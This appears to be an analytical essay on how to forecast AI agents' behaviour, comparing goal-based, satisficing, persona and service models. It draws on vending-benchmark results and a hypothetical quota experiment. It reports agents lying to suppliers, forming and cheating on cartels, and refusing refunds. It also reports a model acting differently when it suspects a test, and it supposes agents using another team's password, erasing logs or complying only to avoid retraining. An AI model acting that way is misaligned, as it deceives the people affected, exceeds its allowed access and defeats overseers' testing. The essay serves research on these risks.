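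Hadfield and Koh resist predicting AI agents' behaviour from their goals, partly because a developer can't specify the right reward for every situation, just as a company can't write a contract that covers everything an employee might do. Even if an agent is optimising something, we can't be sure what. Language models were also trained on many economics textbooks, so their textbook answers may not predict how they will act. And when many agents interact, small differences from human behaviour can grow into large differences in prices or in which agents survive.

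They also pointed to models' poor results on tests of economic reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, did only 33 per cent better than guessing on strategic problems, and most models barely beat guessing when asked to maximise profit. These results are now out of date. By 2026 Soltes was comparing the best models' bargaining and valuations to those of a top MBA student, and newer models have since overtaken the ones he described.

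Some of the differences Hadfield and Koh identify don't depend on how clever the agents are. For example, two AI agents might be able to read each other's code before acting. If each is programmed to cooperate only with an agent whose code matches its own, they can cooperate even in a game played only once. They could keep a price agreement through the last day of the year, so the reasoning that makes a cartel between ordinary maximisers unravel would not apply.

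An owner who wants profit may also earn more with an agent that wants something else. Economists have long known that someone who bargains through a representative often benefits if the representative is less eager to reach a deal. People can't easily change what an employee wants, but they may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If they do, the owner's wish for profit could help us predict which agents firms buy, but it might be a poor guide to how those agents bargain.

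These are reasons to use economic models to identify incentives, such as the gain from a secret price cut, and to check separately whether a given agent responds to them, rather than assume that it wants profit because its owner does.

### The goal in the prompt and the feeling of being tested

In all the vending tests, the agents got their goal from their instructions. An agent that lies to a supplier after reading that only its bank balance matters may be following those instructions as it understands them, without wanting money itself. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about what happens when a business gives an agent a single target than about goals that training might produce. Researchers could test whether the profit goal explains the lying by changing the target. If the same model lied just as often when told to serve as many customers as possible regardless of profit,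 the profit goal would be a poor explanation.

Wording also affects what an agent does. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied an AI agent trading silver in a simulation. Another trader asked it to help push the price past levels that would automatically trigger clients' orders. The agent agreed three to four times as often when the request mentioned losses and blame. When managers used similar language, the agent instead did more trading of its own. Someone who knew only the agent's financial incentives would not have predicted either effect.

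Agents may also detect that the business isn't real. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's account of Andon Labs' findings, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model identified the business as a test and recalled from a paper about the benchmark that each product had a set price sensitivity, reference price and base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

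A maximiser should have been able to profit from knowing how the simulation worked, so the low ranking needs some other explanation. Fable 5.2 may have been trying to behave well in front of an examiner, or its suspicions may have made it too cautious to run a business. A different test supports the idea that it changes its behaviour when it detects that it is being watched. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

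Suspicion could also make an agent behave worse. An agent that believes a supplier is simulated may see no harm in lying to it, much as an honest person will bluff at poker. Misconduct could therefore be more or less common in these tests than in a real business, and the direction of the difference may vary between models.

### The predictions and the results

The assumption that agents maximise profit predicted the kinds of misconduct better than it predicted which agents would commit it. Only the predictions about suppliers and refunds did well, and in both cases an agent could gain at someone else's expense by writing a single email. Predictions did worse when they required an agent to plan months ahead or judge accurately what rivals would do. The last prediction remains open because we can't tell from an agent's final balance how it handled its last few weeks.

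| Subject | What profit maximisation predicts | What agents did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail prices | Margins that reflect customers' price sensitivity | Project Vend's agent sold below cost and gave discounts to almost everyone; later agents' final balances don't isolate their pricing | Wrong for the real shop, unclear for newer models |
| Stock | Orders large enough for wholesale prices, with a reserve supplier | Early agents forgot orders; the best agents now buy well, but Fable 5.2 ordered too little at a time | Increasingly accurate, with exceptions |
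| Suppliers | Hard bargaining, and lies where they pay | Several models invented quotes, and at least one supplier matched one; GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most | Right about the kind of conduct, wrong about some models |
| Refunds | Refusal unless it would reduce later sales | Agents in 2025 tended to please customers; many in 2026 refused refunds, sometimes without considering them | Mostly right for recent models |
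| Rivals | Agreements only where agents expect them to last, and cheating when it would go unnoticed or the end is near | Some agents formed cartels and soon cheated; others refused on principle | Partly right, but too dependent on beliefs about rivals to be a strong test |
| End of the year | No late orders, price cuts to clear stock, and all cash collected | Final balances don't show this | Open; comparing Vending-Bench 2 with AutoVend would test it |

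## Weighing the goal-based forecast against its rivals

Goal-based prediction had a mixed record in the vending tests, so whether a forecaster should keep using it depends on the alternatives. Several other models of AI systems lead to different predictions about the quota experiment, in which an agent has 100 jobs, enough computing time for only 60, and a password to another team's computers. An agent that maximises completed jobs will use the password unless it expects to lose more jobs by getting caught than it would gain.

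### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described searching until an option is good enough and then stopping, which he later named satisficing. He imagined someone selling a house who would be satisfied with $15,000, a threshold he called the aspiration level. Suppose three buyers would offer $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000, in that order. The seller accepts the $16,000 before hearing the third offer.

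A seller who maximises money can behave the same way. Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs $1,250. A seller holding an offer of $15,000 has a one-in-two chance that the next will be better, by $2,500 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is $1,250, which equals the cost. The maximiser therefore also accepts the first offer of $15,000 or more. But if the cost of waiting falls to $200, the maximiser will hold out for $18,000, while a satisficer whose aspiration level hasn't changed will still take $15,000.

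Satisficing makes hard problems manageable. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. A player who looks only for a way to reach a clearly won position, and stops after finding one, might need to examine fewer than 100.

In the quota experiment, a satisficing agent that considers 60 jobs enough will not look for more computing time. One that requires at least 90 will take the first adequate solution it finds, which might be the password or a request to the supervisor. Researchers could therefore test for satisficing by changing the order in which the agent finds these two options. The order should affect what a satisficer does, whereas a maximiser would compare both options regardless.

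In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) argued that much of the evidence for maximising fits satisficing equally well. Economists had long cited people buying less of a product when its price rises as evidence of maximising, but Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that many decision rules, including irrational ones, produce the same result. Someone who spends a random share of $100 on apples, averaging half, will buy an average of 50 apples at $1 each and 25 at $2. Simon also pointed out that top executives earn more in larger companies. A custom of paying managers a fixed multiple of their immediate subordinates' pay could explain this, whereas the maximising explanation needed special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed.

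For firms, predictions about the direction of change have the best record, but their success is little reason to prefer maximising to satisficing. The main weakness of satisficing is that a forecaster rarely knows the aspiration level, which is how good an option must be to be accepted. Simon expected this level to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. The forecaster has to state the level before seeing the result, just as with a goal.

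### What a character would do

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) predicts how AI assistants will behave from their personas, the characters that models learn to produce. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many real people and fictional characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. A forecaster should therefore ask what such a character would do. For example, if the Assistant behaves like a conscientious employee, it would ask its supervisor for more computing quota when it ran out.

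The best evidence for this account comes from cases where narrow training unexpectedly changes a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The programming tasks didn't call for this, but a programmer who slips security flaws into a customer's software is more likely than most to be malicious. The effect disappeared when the requests were explicitly for insecure code, because writing what someone asks for isn't a sign of malice. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

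Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after harmful training. Strengthening the pattern artificially made the model behave worse, and it also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests the training brought out a type of character the model had already learned.

These results suggest a way to test the persona forecast against the maximising one. Researchers could train a copy of the agent to write insecure code and then run the quota experiment again. If the agent only wants to finish jobs, the extra training gives it no new reason to use the password. If it is playing a character, the training may have turned that character into one who steals. Here too, the forecaster has to name the character's traits beforehand. The two forecasts can also agree. For example, instructions to care only about a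 bank balance may lead the agent to play a ruthless trader, who would behave much like a profit-maximiser.

Marks and colleagues aren't sure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the model runs the character as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop playing it. Between these views, the model might have a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If a developer trained such a model to keep users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

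In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message instead of replying to it. In the message, the user tosses a coin to choose between a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the puzzle's side 88 per cent of the time and on the other side 1 per cent of the time. Before its later training, the same model usually gave the two sides about equal chances. The result fits more than one of these views, and Marks and colleagues don't think it settles the question.

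The account may also stop working as systems become more capable. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), J Bostock accepts that it is roughly true of present models, but points out that their training text contains no real examples of a superintelligent assistant. A model that became superintelligent through huge amounts of training on programming and mathematics would have to extrapolate from the characters it knew. Bostock expects the result to differ from what a kind person would become by learning and reflecting, because the two processes are very different.

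Commenters replied that a model wouldn't suddenly have to extrapolate to how a superintelligence behaves, since traits that training had already strengthened would mostly persist. One also pointed out that people have no superintelligent role models either, so enhancing human intelligence might go wrong in the same way. These replies make a gradual change more likely than a sudden one, but they don't show that the final character would be predictable. Marks and colleagues expect that a large increase in post-training could create agency outside the persona. However, they didn't notice the persona account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training.

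### Why later systems may be different

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that today's language models are a poor guide to the systems he expects to follow them. He thinks that when a language model does something skilful, it is nearly always because people would write something similar in similar circumstances.

He illustrates this with rough, partly invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random parameters might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text might raise this to 0.1 per cent, training on judgements of its answers to 1 per cent, and training on problems with checkable solutions to 30 per cent. On these figures, learning to predict text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten by which the probability increases.

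Byrnes expects later systems to learn what to do from reward, as he thinks human brains do, rather than by imitation. Such a system might watch someone queue for ice cream and learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted some. Watching people be kind would teach it how kindness works without making it kind. He expects these systems to pursue their goals with no concern for people unless someone works out how to write a reward that makes kindness attractive in itself. If he is right, the persona account could predict today's agents well but fail completely for their successors.

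Nobody has built the kind of system Byrnes describes, so his forecast depends on his theory of how brains learn. But part of his argument also applies to language models. The more a model's abilities come from reward for solving problems by any means that works, the less reason we have to expect it to act like the people whose writing it first learned from. The persona account therefore deserves less weight for a model with a great deal of such training. That alone doesn't justify trusting a goal-based forecast, because a system trained entirely by reward can still acquire an unexpected goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

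### Goals that stop at the edge of a task

An agent may pursue a goal skilfully in some situations and not in others. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debated this possibility in *Context-dependent consequentialism* (2024). They asked whether an AI that can complete a six-month research project would also break into a server to get more computing power.

MacDermott thought the AI might never consider breaking into a server to finish the project, even if it knew how and could plan experiments, test ideas and revise its aims. A system may not use everything it knows when it plans. If it learned from records of human research, it might combine human tactics in new ways but still do only the kinds of things researchers do.

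Gillen answered that researchers constantly have to notice what they lack and get it, so an AI that can do original research must have learned this habit well enough to use it in unfamiliar situations. He said he could find more than ten steps in any novel six-month project that differ more from the AI's training data than getting extra computers does. MacDermott had no refutation, though neither of them had a precise way to measure how different two tasks are for a learning system.

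In the quota experiment, researchers could put two obstacles in the agent's way, a corrupted data file and the exhausted quota. A maximiser would try to get round both. An agent whose goals operate only within its usual work might repair the file skilfully but treat the quota as fixed. The researchers should also ask the agent how someone could get more computing time, to check that it knows. If Gillen is right, the difference in how agents treat the two obstacles should shrink as they take on longer and more original projects.

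*Two Tales of AI Takeover* (2024) explains why it matters for forecasts of catastrophe whether an AI can be predicted from its goals. One parasite makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it. The ant's foraging helps it survive and its climbing helps the parasite, so no single goal predicts all of its behavior well. Stories in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can seize power later require an AI that isn't divided in this way. Its preferences have to stay the same across situations and concern events after its current task ends. An agent can be very good at overcoming obstacles within each task without meeting either condition.

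### Steering towards an ideal

Richard Ngo, who had asked Yudkowsky for predictions in 2021, proposed a replacement for utility functions in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A goal-model represents how an agent wants the world to be, just as its world-model represents how the world is. A utility function can score any possible outcome, but usually by simple features, such as how much of each good someone consumes. A goal-model is richly detailed but useful mainly for outcomes close to the ideal it describes. An architect may know precisely how every part of a cathedral should fit together, yet be unable to say whether a 60 per cent chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 40 per cent chance of another.

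Ngo compares such an agent to a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards a target without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a given distance. Steering this way works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A schoolchild who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and first has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people also make these choices by steering towards an image of themselves as good or successful.

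Suppose the agent in the quota experiment has an ideal of a well-run project, in which the jobs are finished and nobody has broken the rules. It would ask for more time or correct its own wasteful code, since both bring the project closer to the ideal. To test whether an agent works this way, researchers could raise the number of jobs that the password would allow. A maximiser that also disliked breaking rules would use the password once enough jobs depended on it. An agent steering towards the ideal might never use it, however many jobs were at stake, and might behave erratically if the project was going so badly that no available action resembled the ideal.

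Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and it doesn't yet give probabilities. A comment on his post describes a related system that researchers have built, which learns from records of games and then predicts what a player would do given that the player eventually wins. It plays reasonably well without a utility function, but it can copy what winners do even when that isn't what causes winning. For example, if doctors gave a strong drug only to their sickest patients, most survivors would not have taken it. A system that imitated the treatment of survivors, without records of how sick patients were, would withhold the drug even if the drug saved lives. Anyone who assumed the system was maximising survival would expect it to give the drug.

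### Services with nothing further to want

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that highly capable AI could be many separate services, each with a limited task, instead of a single agent. As the *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex observes, a superhuman version of Google Translate would still be only a translation app. It would have no use for more computers once it had translated the sentence it was given.

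Drexler also argued that stronger optimisation can make a system less dangerous, contrary to a common assumption. If developers try to limit computing power, making a system better at a limited task will tend to remove any abilities and plans that the task doesn't need, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Many services together don't add up to one large agent either. Some can compete to propose plans while others look for faults in them, and a user can consult one without going through the rest.

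If a company ran the 100 jobs as 100 separate requests to such a service, no part of the system would have a reason to use the password. Each request would end when its job did, and the last 40 jobs would wait. To decide whether this model applies, a forecaster can check the system's design for a part that keeps track of the total and can choose how to raise it, as the single agent in the original experiment does.

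Companies have since deployed many agents of that kind. Some work is also hard to divide, since an editor, for example, has to keep a whole book in mind to judge one chapter. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that powerful agents might emerge unintentionally from systems of services and, according to the *Book Review*, conceded that someone would eventually build a general agent.

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Drexler argues that the burden of proof favours his view, because his opponents have to show that dangerous autonomy will emerge in all sufficiently capable AI, whereas he has to show only that some capable designs avoid it. That is fair in a dispute about what is possible, but a forecaster needs to know which designs developers will choose, and they may not choose a safe one just because it exists.

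### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster who can't tell which model fits an agent can give each a weight, meaning the probability that it is the right description, and average their predictions. The following example is invented and uses only three of the models. The question is whether an agent will work around a limit on its resources. The forecaster gives the maximiser model a weight of 0.5, the persona model 0.3 and the satisficing model 0.2. If the maximiser model is right, the agent will work around the limit with probability 0.8. The persona model puts this at 0.1, and the satisficing model at 0.3. The forecast is

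0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.49

Researchers then test the agent, and it complies with the limit. Suppose first that it behaves in tests as it would in ordinary use, so the probabilities of compliance under the three models are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. To update the weights, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by its probability of compliance, then divides each result by the sum of all three so that the new weights add up to 1.

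| Model | Old weight | Probability of complying | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.196 |
| Persona | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.529 |
| Satisficer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.275 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.51 | 1 |

The new forecast is

0.196 × 0.8 + 0.529 × 0.1 + 0.275 × 0.3 = 0.29

A maximiser that suspects a test has a reason to comply, because its developers might retrain or replace it if it broke the rule. If the maximiser would comply with probability 0.7, its product in the table becomes 0.35 and the total becomes 0.76. The new weights are 0.461, 0.355 and 0.184, and the forecast is

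0.461 × 0.8 + 0.355 × 0.1 + 0.184 × 0.3 = 0.46

The agent complied in both cases, but a result favours one model over another only to the extent that the models gave it different probabilities. In the original calculation, compliance was 4.5 times as probable under the persona model as under the maximiser model. If the maximiser might suspect a test, the ratio falls to about 1.3. Byrnes makes a similar point about training, where rewarding a model for being nice strengthens both niceness that will last and niceness that will end when an opportunity comes, because the two look the same until then.

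A long record of good behaviour can even make bad behaviour seem more likely. Suppose there is a 62.5 per cent chance that a maximiser can recognise every test, in which case it always complies, and that otherwise it complies a fifth of the time. Its overall probability of complying in one test is still 0.7, but if the agent complies in ten tests in a row, the forecast rises to 62 per cent. This is because an agent with the Assistant's persona, which breaks the limit one time in ten, has only about a 35 per cent chance of complying in all ten tests, while a maximiser that recognises tests always complies. This calculation assumes that the persona's lapses are independent. If an agent that complied once would always comply, ten tests would provide little more evidence than one.

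Bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour. If the agent had broken the limit in the test, the forecast would have risen to 70 per cent without suspicion of a test and 59 per cent with it. Researchers could learn more from good behaviour by making the test harder to recognise or by observing the agent in ordinary work. This is worth doing because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when its instructions mentioned a benchmark.

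The weights are judgements, and the forecaster should base them as far as possible on how well each model has predicted similar agents. The three models also leave out the other possibilities described above, and they overlap, since a persona can have goals. A weighted average is still better than using only the most likely model, which would have given a forecast of 80 per cent before the test and, without suspicion, 10 per cent after it.

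### Acting on a model that is probably wrong

A forecaster may have good reason to act on a model that they think is probably wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a maximiser would erase the logs of its actions with probability 0.5, and that no other kind of agent would erase them. Losing the logs would cost the company $500,000, and keeping protected copies costs $10,000. A forecaster who gives the maximiser model a weight of 5 per cent would expect the company to lose 0.05 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $12,500, if it had no copies. That is more than the copies cost, so the company should pay for them even though the agent probably isn't a maximiser.

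Expensive precautions require more confidence. If an agent that worked around its limit would also cost the company $500,000, and replacing it with human staff would cost $200,000, the replacement is worthwhile only if the probability of a workaround is above 40 per cent. The company should replace the agent if the forecast is 46 per cent and keep it if the forecast is 29 per cent, so its decision depends on whether the agent could have suspected the test. When the company can't find out, a reversible precaution has an advantage over an irreversible one.

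This reasoning can protect a poor model from correction. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny weight on the model will justify almost any precaution, so the model stays in use however badly it predicts. The precaution may also remove evidence against the model. If an agent can't reach the other team's computers, nobody can observe whether it would have left them alone. And anyone who wants to keep the maximiser model can explain each instance of good behaviour by saying that the agent suspected a test.

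Simon thought economists were similarly lenient with their own theory. They insisted that firms maximise, but they accepted a theory that was good enough for its purpose, even when it was badly wrong about individual firms. "They believe that businessmen maximize," Simon said, "but they know that economic theorists satisfice." He objected that researchers could observe decisions directly, so they didn't have to settle for rough agreement with data on whole markets. AI researchers have even less reason to settle for rough agreement.

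The best protection is to keep the weight given to the maximiser model separate from the decision about precautions. The size of a possible harm is a reason to take precautions, but not evidence that the model is true, so only the model's predictive successes and failures should change its weight. The forecaster should also count the harm a precaution might do, such as leaving urgent jobs unfinished. If a precaution hides what the agent would do without it, researchers can remove it in an isolated copy of the system and observe the agent there.

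Researchers can also test whether the agent is suspicious. If it complies because it suspects a test, it should comply less often as they remove the signs of one. The forecaster should say in advance how large a drop to expect. If the agent still complies at the same rate when it has no sign that anyone is testing it, the figure of 0.7 for a suspicious maximiser must fall towards 0.2, and the forecast towards 29 per cent. The maximiser model would then have a weight of about 20 per cent, enough to justify copying the logs but not replacing the agent.
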